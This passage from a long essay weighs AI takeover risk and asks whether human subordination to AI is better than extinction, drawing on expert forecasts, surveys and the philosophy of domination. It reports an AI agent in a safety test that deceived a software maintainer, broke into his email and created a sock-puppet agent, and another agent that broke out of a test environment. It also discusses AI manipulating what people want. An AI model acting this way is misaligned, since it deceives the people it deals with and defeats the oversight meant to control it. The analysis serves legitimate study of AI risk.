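
which means that p is more than 20%. If takeovers caused all of these deaths and each killed half of the people alive, the chance of a takeover within the audience's lifetime would have to exceed 40%. That fits his other statements, but it is still compatible with most of the audience dying of something else.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI prevents people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*). This single figure includes extinction, subordination and disasters that humanity could recover from.

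Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood, gives a 35–40% chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to a summary of an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). Combined with his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of extinction if a takeover happens, this implies a 9–10% chance of extinction through takeover and a 26–30% chance of a takeover that some people survive. Subordination is then about three times as likely as extinction, although it includes some outcomes in which many people die.

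### What the surveys asked

The largest survey of experts is by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, who questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All of them had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The researchers saw different versions of AI Impacts' joint question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment:

| Version | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% |
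| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

The answers are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the last version cannot be more likely than the first, but its median was twice as high. Describing a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Since a change in wording doubled the median, we should be wary of reading much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

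Respondents' expectations about the speed of progress are also outdated. In 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A respondent who takes the progress of 2026 seriously might now give a higher or lower estimate of the risk as well.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate was 25%, and a minority who gave very large numbers raised the mean to 34%. These respondents know the arguments best, but many chose their careers because they already found the arguments convincing, so it is unclear how much weight their average deserves. Dellinger adds that some of those who issue warnings work for non-profits that need to raise money, and that urgency helps them do so.

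The 2023 survey asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so its results don't show how respondents would divide their estimates between the two. Applying someone else's ratio, such as Greenblatt's one in four, would not solve this problem, because people who expect a disaster may have very different views about what it would look like.

Medians cause a further difficulty, since they don't add up. Suppose three researchers answer separate questions:

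| | Extinction | Subordination | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First researcher | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Third researcher | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The median for each separate outcome is 1%, but the median for either one occurring is 10%. A later survey about extinction alone could therefore produce a far lower median than the 2023 survey even if nobody had changed their mind. Means would avoid this problem because, unlike medians, they add up, but a few extreme answers can dominate them.

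The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to separating the outcomes. In it, 169 people forecast several disasters and tried to persuade one another. They included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions. The institute asked separately how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

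| Median forecast for 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |

In both groups, the estimate for extinction is about a fifth or a quarter of the estimate for catastrophe. This is close to Greenblatt's ratio, though his is conditional on takeover and theirs on mass death, which could also come from people misusing AI. The tournament also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, so it would have included a case where 200 people survived in a shelter, which Greenblatt's definition would not.

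These questions distinguish outcomes by whether people die, but they do not measure subordination. A forecaster who was certain that an AI would permanently take control of the world without killing anyone could have answered zero to both, because that outcome would not have counted as either kind of disaster.

The superforecasters' low figures deserve some weight because they are good at avoiding exaggerated predictions. However, they have underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating danger, but someone who expects advanced AI to arrive late will naturally assign less risk to this century.

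A smaller study by the institute, published in 2024, tried to find out why people disagree. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the subject for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The question covered extinction and unrecoverable collapse, so it too left out comfortable life under AI rule. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly wrong eventually but was unlikely to do so soon.

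### Reasons to doubt that control will be lost

A takeover requires several things to go wrong, and the combined probability can be low even if each step is quite likely. Carlsmith's 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 is the product of six estimates, one for each premise of his argument:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith starts with a 65% chance that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 and an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to do so. Both now look far too low. Raising them to 100% roughly doubles the overall result, to 10%. A much higher result requires more pessimism about the next three steps. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that safe AI will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive AI, a 65% chance that some of the dangerous systems will seek power in very harmful ways, and a 40% chance that this will grow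 until nearly all of humanity is disempowered.

Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the estimate. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so each additional step tends to lower the product. The steps also depend on each other. If people fail to notice a dangerous AI in time to stop its first attack, they may well fail to stop the second.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI systems that improve themselves would probably not cause explosive growth in intelligence. His reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, that any one slow stage can hold up the whole process, and that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement in performance. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct problems.

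Evidence from 2026 weakens Thorstad's objection. In his September statement, Christiano acknowledges that the evidence is very uncertain, but he thinks the feedback may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, the first six months after AI fully takes over AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The objection could still be right, since nobody has yet observed AI research running without people.

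Thorstad also questions the argument that advanced AI would seek power. Mathematicians have proved that, for many possible goals, the best plan keeps an agent's options open, and some researchers take this as a sign that advanced AI would seek power. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* argues that the leading theorems do not establish this. An agent can keep its options open, as a person does by saving money, without coming close to permanently disempowering humanity.

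This objection does not depend on how fast AI improves, so recent progress in mathematics does little to answer it. Recent misbehaviour is more relevant. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from Christiano's lectures, in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing a Claude agent. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on a public site. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user to make the request seem reasonable.

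The agent was pursuing an assigned task and showed no interest in ruling anyone, so this was not an attempted takeover. But it deceived a human who was in its way without being told to, and a takeover would require that kind of behaviour. The sceptic can fairly reply that people caught the deception. An AI that starts with small, clumsy acts of defiance gives its developers many chances to correct it before one succeeds.

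Developers also have commercial reasons to correct it, because customers do not want a system that breaks into email accounts. In 2023 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that AI would not take over even if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it. He had found no argument that a takeover was overwhelmingly likely by default. His later warnings put much more weight on speed, because developers need time between generations of AI to fix problems as they appear.

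### Priors from reference classes

Another way to estimate an unprecedented risk is to look at how often similar things have happened. **Laplace's rule of succession** turns such a record into a probability. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If there have been 100 major new technologies and none has ended human control of the future, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, or about 1%. Many sceptics reason roughly this way, which is why they demand strong evidence before accepting a much higher figure. One weakness of this reasoning is that nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone, so any past record will contain no such cases. More importantly, earlier technologies such as printing presses and steam engines could not make plans. If the class includes only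 technologies that can pursue goals against human resistance, it is almost empty, and with no cases at all the rule gives 50%, which only reflects a lack of evidence.

Hinton prefers a different reference class. According to Field, he told the Toronto audience that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. By that standard, it would be surprising if humans kept control of AI. But people design AI systems to be useful and can test, retrain or switch them off, whereas early humans evolved without any such control by chimpanzees. The comparison is more informative about what happens after people have lost those abilities.

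Our own relatives are the closest cases for estimating the chance of extinction after disempowerment. Seven species of non-human great ape have lived alongside modern humans, and all seven are endangered but still exist. Laplace's rule applied to these apes gives a chance of 1/9, or 11%. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive within the past 100,000 years, and all are now extinct, which gives 5/6, or 83%. Combining the two groups gives 5/13, or 38%.

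None of these figures should be taken literally. Nobody knows how far modern humans were responsible for the disappearance of the Neanderthals, some of whose genes survive in people today. It is also unclear whether we would be more like the other humans or the apes. The other humans lived much like our ancestors and could compete with them for food and territory, while the apes mostly stayed in forests that people did not yet want. This suggests that people would be in most danger while they could still compete with AI, and again if AI came to want the places where they live.

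Greenblatt gives only a 5% chance to extinction from the takeover itself, partly because most human coups kill few people. Industrial expansion, which he considers the most likely cause of extinction, has no good reference class, because no conqueror has ever been able to make the planet uninhabitable within a few decades and live on comfortably afterwards.

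## What it means to lose the power to decide humanity's future

Under a powerful and kind AI, people might live longer and more comfortably than anyone does today. They would still be disenfranchised, in Bales's term, because AI systems would make the decisions that shape civilisation. How much people would lose depends partly on how much say humanity has over its future now, which is less than phrases like "human control" suggest.

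### How humanity decides anything

An objector could say that humanity has never decided its future, so AI cannot take that power away. There is no world government, and most people have very little influence on large events. Even an equal share in every decision would give each person only one eight-billionth of the say. Nobody chose to have an industrial revolution or to warm the climate. Both resulted from countless choices by people who were trying to do something else, such as sell cloth or heat a house.

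Humanity can influence civilisation without having a plan. Bales relates this influence to what Amy Allen calls "power-with", people's ability to act together for shared ends. People make a civilisation through billions of separate choices about work, family, religion and politics, even though none of them designed it. Different countries can also try different things, so other countries need not adopt one government's bad idea.

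People can also correct some of their mistakes. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. AI could weaken this ability without seizing power. Bales mentions that widespread use of AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or influence it.

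Humanity also has no outside master. Human rulers have often been brutal, but they grew old and needed soldiers, and sometimes their subjects overthrew them. People can still change course, and they could lose that freedom even though, as the objector says, humanity doesn't plan its future.

Even if each person lost only one eight-billionth of the influence over humanity's future, humanity would lose all of it. How bad that is depends partly on who had the influence before. Bales contrasts a cruel dictator losing control of a society with a democracy losing it.

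### Why a kind master is still a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, a theory of freedom. Pettit thinks people are not free if they can do what they want only because somebody powerful lets them. On the more common view, called negative liberty, they are free as long as nobody actually stops them.

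According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it

1. has the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without having to respect the interests of the people affected as they see them. A tax interferes with people's choices but need not dominate them if they can effectively challenge it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) illustrates Pettit's view with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

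Sparrow considers two ways in which a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their good, but then it would be a benevolent dictator, and people could not resist if they disagreed about what was good for them. Or it might ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service does for a government. Sparrow finds some merit in this suggestion, but citizens of a free country can also check their government's power, and ultimately overthrow it, if it fails to convince them. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Indeed, writers on AI risk want it to be friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to restrain it.

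This dependence would also affect everyday life. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Under an AI that could do as it liked, people would have reason to keep guessing what it wanted and to avoid annoying it, and they would find it harder to plan. Sparrow expects many women and many employees to recognise this from dealing with someone who can make trouble for them on a whim.

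One difficulty for the theory is that almost everyone depends on somebody's restraint. A democracy's army could probably overthrow its government, and citizens rely largely on soldiers not wanting to. If the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, people in the freest countries are already dominated, and AI rule would change less than Sparrow suggests. The best reply is that a coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Pettit also accepts that domination comes in degrees, so people under an unbeatable AI would be almost completely dominated and citizens with a loyal army only slightly.

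The theory also fits a takeover better than gradual disempowerment, because Pettit's definition requires somebody who can interfere. In Critch's story of companies that end up trading only with each other, no single company rules the world or could change its course. People would lose the ability to correct mistakes even though they had no master.

### Loyal, elected and removable rulers

Sparrow considers rule by an AI to be domination even if the AI would never want to harm people, because it could harm them if it wanted to, but admits that this case strains republican intuitions. On this view, people would keep their freedom only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a system with fixed desires would count as a genuine agent.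 Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

A more serious problem is that the AI's idea of human interests could be wrong. If people in 1800 had built an AI and permanently given it their view of what was good for women, it might have followed that view faithfully ever since, and nobody could have corrected it. An AI that followed people's current instructions would avoid this, but then people would still be deciding, so the AI would not really be their ruler.

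People's consent to an AI ruler matters less if they can't withdraw it. The basketball players in Bales's example consent to their coach's authority, but they can leave the team. A vote to accept an AI ruler forever would be a last act of self-government, binding everyone who voted against it and everyone born afterwards. According to the official results, about 97% of French voters approved of Louis-Napoleon becoming emperor in November 1852. The vote gave them no regular way to remove him, and his rule ended only when he lost a war in 1870. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pet in some circumstances. Avoiding certain extinction would be an obvious candidate.

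A handover that people could revoke at any time fits Pettit's view much better, because the AI would keep its power only as long as they approved. But to use this right, they would need to notice that something was wrong, agree to act, run the economy without the AI and make it give up power. If they had an independent 80% chance of managing each step, they would succeed about 41% of the time. And if the AI would step down only because it was well behaved, people would again depend on its goodwill.

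### The case for accepting a good ruler

Not everyone dislikes the idea of being a pet. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them. Luck points out that a lot depends on who is right. Most people board planes despite a small chance of a fatal crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without calculating the odds. If even friendly AI would be bad for people, deciding not to build superintelligence is similarly easy.

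Luck sets out Sparrow's argument as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

But the same reasoning seems to apply to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow it or meet it as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, even if he would never intervene. Luck thinks people who would welcome such a being should reject the first premise and want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stopping them for the right reasons.

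To support this, Luck imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against people's interests, so humanity goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, although people in it are less free. But the example shows only that somebody should stop people from committing atrocities against others. A police force with narrow powers could do that without deciding everything else about civilisation.

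Parents are a more familiar example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible but should have some power to interfere in their lives as they see fit, because removing it completely would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. Trustees similarly control money for people who are not yet ready to manage it, and constitutions prevent majorities from doing some things they want to do.

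All of these arrangements have limits that AI rule might lack. Children grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents or dismiss a dishonest trustee. Citizens can amend a constitution. An AI that nobody could overrule would answer to no court, and people might never become capable enough for it to consider them ready to govern themselves. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, and is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. The comparison with God has a similar weakness, because God in this argument is good by definition, while an AI's goodness would depend on how well its developers had trained it.

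The strongest argument for AI rule is welfare. About 60 million people die every year. If a kind AI could prevent half of those deaths, refusing its rule for ten years would lead to 300 million preventable deaths, and it is hard to tell a parent with a dying child that self-government is worth more. Sparrow says that the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify giving up freedom, and preventing so many deaths would qualify. But AI could probably provide many of these benefits as a tool under human control, so the loss of freedom should be weighed only against the extra good AI could do by ruling.

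Control also protects welfare. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press, because governments that ignore hunger lose elections. A superintelligence might not need elections to learn that people were hungry, but it would need a reason to care. If its goals were slightly wrong, people who had kept some control could intervene.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov assumes that if humanity has a long future, it will live under superintelligent governance whether AI takes over or people succeed in giving it good values. On this view, people can still affect what kind of ruler they get and how many resources they keep. Nesov thinks a good ruler could leave some problems unsolved so that people would have meaningful challenges. But it would also have to protect the rest of the world from human mistakes, so even well-treated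 people could not do whatever they collectively decided.

### Hinton's maternal AI

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts towards humans. Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026) reports that he doubted technology companies could keep people "dominant" over AI systems, and that he estimated a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction. EFE's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) also describes AI as a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby, as an alternative to an obedient assistant.

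A baby has some influence over a much more capable adult, because its mother finds its crying hard to ignore, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. A good mother also wants her child to become independent, whereas humanity might never catch up with a superintelligence. A maternal AI would have to decide for itself when, if ever, people could run their own affairs. It might also be overprotective and forbid mountaineering or risky research. Luck notes that Pettit considers this sort of paternalism a clear case of domination, because the ruler acts on its own view of people's interests and treats their view as inferior.

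If people are going to depend on something stronger than themselves, however, maternal care would be a much better basis for survival than the slight concern that Greenblatt and Christiano discuss. Hinton's proposal makes most sense as a plan for when people cannot keep control. He still supports restraint too, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

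Hinton repeated his call to give AI maternal instincts at a summit in New York in 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for making predictions. Even a prediction tool would be good enough if it reliably protected people, whether or not it felt anything like a mother's love. The difficulty is making sure that it keeps protecting them once it has far more power than it had in training.

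### When AI shapes what people want

People under AI rule might sincerely say they are happy with it. Their approval would normally be good evidence in its favour, but the AI could have produced that approval. Bales, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, notes that one way to exercise power over people is to change what they believe and want to suit your own ends.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we think AI rule is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and then learn that most of them approve. If most people would approve with a probability of 90% under good rule and 20% under bad rule, the chance that the rule is good rises from 50% to

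0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If a bad AI could persuade people to approve of it as often as they would approve of a good one, the chance stays at 50%, and their approval is no evidence of how good the rule is.

Manipulation would also undermine Pettit's eyeball test. Sparrow points out that the test assumes people have a fairly accurate sense of their relationships. An AI could keep all the power while teaching people to feel like its equals, and they would then pass the test because they could face it without fear.

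Rejecting every preference that AI had influenced would be too strict, because parents, schools and advertisers already shape what people want. Even an honest AI that taught children and answered billions of questions would do the same. Approval is more convincing if people can hear criticism from sources the AI does not control, and if they have sometimes rejected its decisions. We could also ask whether people would still approve if they knew what had led them to approve. But an AI that controlled their education and news could influence that answer too, so people would need to protect independent sources before handing over power.

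### Whether AI systems deserve a say

Some AI systems might have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. If so, it might be wrong for humans to decide everything. If AI systems were persons, Pettit's definition of domination would also apply to human power over them, since a company that can retrain or delete a model whenever it likes has arbitrary power over it. Sparrow sees a "profound tension" between AI's freedom and humanity's, because people could be secure only if AI were unable to want certain things.

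Moral status alone does not entitle anyone to a vote. Animals and small children matter morally, but they do not vote. AI systems would have a stronger case for a vote if they could also understand political questions, had to live with the results and could accept decisions that went against them. Nobody yet knows how to establish that an AI has interests, and a system trained to talk like a person may produce text claiming interests whether or not it has any.

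Even if AI systems had such a claim, giving each of them an equal vote would cause a practical problem, because software is easy to copy. A million AIs that doubled in number every year would outnumber eight billion people after 13 years. People might prefer to give AI systems as a group a fixed share of the votes, or to require both groups to agree on the most important decisions. A fixed share would be unfair to individual AIs if there were very many of them, but it would remove the incentive to make copies in order to win elections.

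In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov takes a different approach, in which "the future of humanity" can include minds that were never human, but includes very alien AIs only if humanity would properly understand and endorse them on reflection. This lets people welcome AI systems as partners or successors, which agrees with Carlsmith's condition that people should share power knowingly. It could also be unfair to an AI that deserved a say but that nobody liked. Even that AI would be entitled only to a share in decisions, so if it shut humans out, it would wrong them in much the same way that excluding it had wronged the AI.

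### What companies and governments have promised

Leaders of AI companies have begun to treat human control as valuable in itself. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Sparrow similarly argues that good motives are not enough, but concludes that people should reconsider researching AI at all, while Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to build smarter AI.

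They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. The statement leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but no institution can currently make that decision for all of humanity.

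Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*. That describes the text fairly, though perhaps not OpenAI's behaviour. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, on the day the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays suggest that both companies will give up some speed for safety, but giving up superintelligence altogether would be a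 far larger sacrifice.

Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). A promise not to surrender control is most useful against a deliberate handover. If human influence fades gradually, there may be no single decision that anyone would recognise as surrender.

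Governments have made vaguer commitments. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account includes no reply from Trump on AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

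"Human control" in Xi's sense would include rule by a few officials who commanded obedient AI systems and answered to nobody. These officials would prevent AI from ruling, but everyone else might have no more say than under AI rule, at least until the officials died or lost power.

The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention it. Being involved is a weaker requirement than being in control. An officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day, with no time to check them, is involved in every strike, though the AI makes most of the decisions.

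## Whether extinction is worse than subordination

People lose self-government whether they die out or live on under AI, so the comparison depends on the deaths, the lives of any survivors, and what the AI does with the rest of the universe. Bostrom put genocide and permanent enslavement in the same class, as examples of terminal harm to a single people. Replying to a reader of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung accepts that there are important ethical differences between milder disempowerment and a worse kind that includes both extinction and perpetual oppression.

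### One set of numbers, three standards

Suppose humanity could have reached four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. In one case, an AI takes over and leaves people four of those galaxies, a billionth of the total, and all eight billion people now alive survive and live well. In the other, the AI kills everyone and does nothing of value with the stars.

If value grows in proportion to resources, subordination loses 99.9999999% of what was possible and extinction loses 100%. The difference is negligible compared with what humanity loses in both cases, but it is huge in absolute terms, since the four galaxies humanity keeps under subordination contain fifty stars for every person now alive.

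If only deaths among people now living count, the two outcomes are eight billion deaths apart, and subordination is no worse than keeping control.

Between these extremes, each doubling of resources might add the same amount of value. Counting from one star, all the reachable stars amount to about 68.4 doublings and four galaxies to about 38.5, so subordination would keep 56% of the value. The starting point is arbitrary, and counting from the sunlight that reaches Earth would raise the figure to 70%.

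Extinction is worse on all three standards, but how much people should risk to avoid subordination depends on the standard. In a hypothetical case, people can either accept comfortable subordination or fight, and they keep control if they win and die out if they lose.

| Standard | Lost through subordination | Lost through extinction | Fight if the chance of winning is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
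| Value grows in proportion to resources | 99.9999999% | 100% | Above one in a billion |
| Every doubling adds the same value | 44% | 100% | Above 56% |
| Only deaths of people now living count | Nothing | Eight billion lives | Never high enough |

Someone who followed the first standard and cared only about the total would treat humanity much as an indifferent AI would. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, argues that most kinds of utilitarian would ruin nearly all existing beings if given absolute power, for instance by taking everyone's food and energy to produce more pleasure elsewhere. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* rejects the whole approach, questioning why anyone should care about 10^58 digital people who may never exist.

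Counting only deaths also leaves out too much. Everyone alive today will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously, so extinction brings these deaths forward. If each of 8 billion people lost 40 years, the total loss would be 320 billion years of life. If people instead died out over two centuries because they stopped having children, nobody alive today would need to die early, so by this standard nothing would be lost. Most people would still think it was terrible. *Existential risk as common cause* mentions the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that even egoists have reason to care whether humanity survives, because much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if humanity were about to end.

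### Lives worse than death

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the survivors live well. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, the end of sentient life is not the worst outcome imaginable, because sentient beings could instead exist in great agony.

Suppose an AI gives people terrible lives with probability b and good lives otherwise, and a terrible life is k times as bad as a good life is good. Surviving is then better than extinction on average if

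b < 1 / (1 + k).

If a terrible life under an AI would be k times as bad as a good life would be good, survival is better than extinction in expectation only when the chance of terrible lives is below 1/(k + 1). That is about 9% if k is 10 and about 1% if k is 100. An AI that could keep people alive indefinitely might make k very large. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could therefore prefer certain extinction to survival under an AI whose intentions nobody knew.

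It is hard to say how likely such lives are. An AI that only wants resources has no reason to make anyone suffer, except perhaps to carry out a threat, and Greenblatt considers this unlikely in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt adds that an AI with specific preferences about humans could produce a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably far less bad than one filled with deliberate suffering.

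People could also end up badly off under an AI that meant to please them. In the exchange with Christiano collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Soares imagines an AI that uses a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people wish for things that leave them alive and well. Soares compares the rest to teenagers with foolish philosophies who suddenly get the power to commit to them forever. This danger is real, but a life ruined by bad wishes need not be worse than death.

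Extinction does not rule out suffering, because an AI that killed everyone could still create other minds that suffered. With four billion galaxies, it could create far more of them than there are people. For anyone mainly concerned with suffering, what the AI does with its own share of the galaxies may therefore matter more than whether it spares humanity.

### What a chance of recovery is worth

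Survivors might one day regain control, in which case their subordination would not have been permanent, but humanity could not recover from extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a 1% chance of recovering everything would make survival worth about a hundredth of the best possible future, instead of a billionth without that chance.

It is doubtful that humans who escaped subordination could recover everything they had lost. The delay itself would matter little, because waiting a thousand years loses only about one part in 5.5 million of what humanity could reach. But the AI would probably send out probes in the meantime, and nobody could overtake those that had left at nearly the speed of light. People who regained control of Earth after a century might therefore find that they had regained only Earth and whatever lay nearby. To recover more, they would need to regain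 control early or take control of the distant AI systems as well.

If only people now living matter, recovery has value mainly if it comes within their lifetimes and improves their lives, and a failed uprising could get them killed. A small chance of recovery could therefore be a reason for caution to somebody who cares about their children, even though it is the best reason to preserve humanity for somebody who cares about the far future.

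### AI successors with worthwhile lives

The comparison so far has given no value to the AI's own civilisation. Suppose instead that AI successors had lives worth living and made each star one-hundredth as valuable as people would have.

| Outcome | Value in proportion to resources | Equal value for every doubling | Deaths of people now living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People keep control | 100% | 100% | None |
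| Subordination to an AI with no worthwhile life | 0.0000001% | 56% | None |
| Extinction, with worthwhile AI successors | 1% | 1% | Eight billion |
| Extinction, with no worthwhile successors | 0% | 0% | Eight billion |

If value grows in proportion to resources, extinction followed by these successors is ten million times better than comfortable subordination to an AI with no inner life. Under the other two standards, subordination is still better by a wide margin. If each doubling of resources adds equal value, extinction is better only if the successors are more than 56% as valuable as people would have been.

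People have long disagreed about whether any AI would have a worthwhile life. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, quotes an account of an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Musk said that humanity would then be doomed, and Page accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

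Christiano summarises a more careful case for respecting AI successors. Humans and AI systems probably want different things, and from a human point of view it would be better if humans got their way. But people should not go to any lengths to get it or keep AI systems as slaves forever, because they would not want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. Earlier generations also had to accept that their descendants would have different values. According to Christiano, the AI researcher Rich Sutton agrees that, other things equal, it would be better to hand the future to human minds running on computers. Sutton still finds efforts to align AI morally horrifying, because he expects them in practice to be an attempt to create a slave society.

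The usual reply is that an AI might fill the universe with something worthless, such as paperclips. Christiano finds this less persuasive if "paperclips" stands for whatever strange and varied things an alien mind might want. Soares thinks such a future could still be a great loss. There is little evidence for either view, because no AI has built a civilisation.

Even if we give AI minds moral weight, it isn't obvious how to count them. Shulman says many AIs may care mainly about the outside world rather than their own experiences, and he thinks it would be wrong to ignore those concerns. He also thinks one AI running billions of bodies would matter more than a billionth as much as separate minds running on the same machines.

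None of this does much to justify killing people. A civilisation of happy AIs could leave humanity four galaxies and still have 99.9999999% of the stars. If it killed eight billion people to get the remaining billionth, that would be some evidence that it was not a successor worth hoping for. This would not apply to an AI that would lose a war to its rivals if it spared people.

### Whether the difference should change anyone's plans

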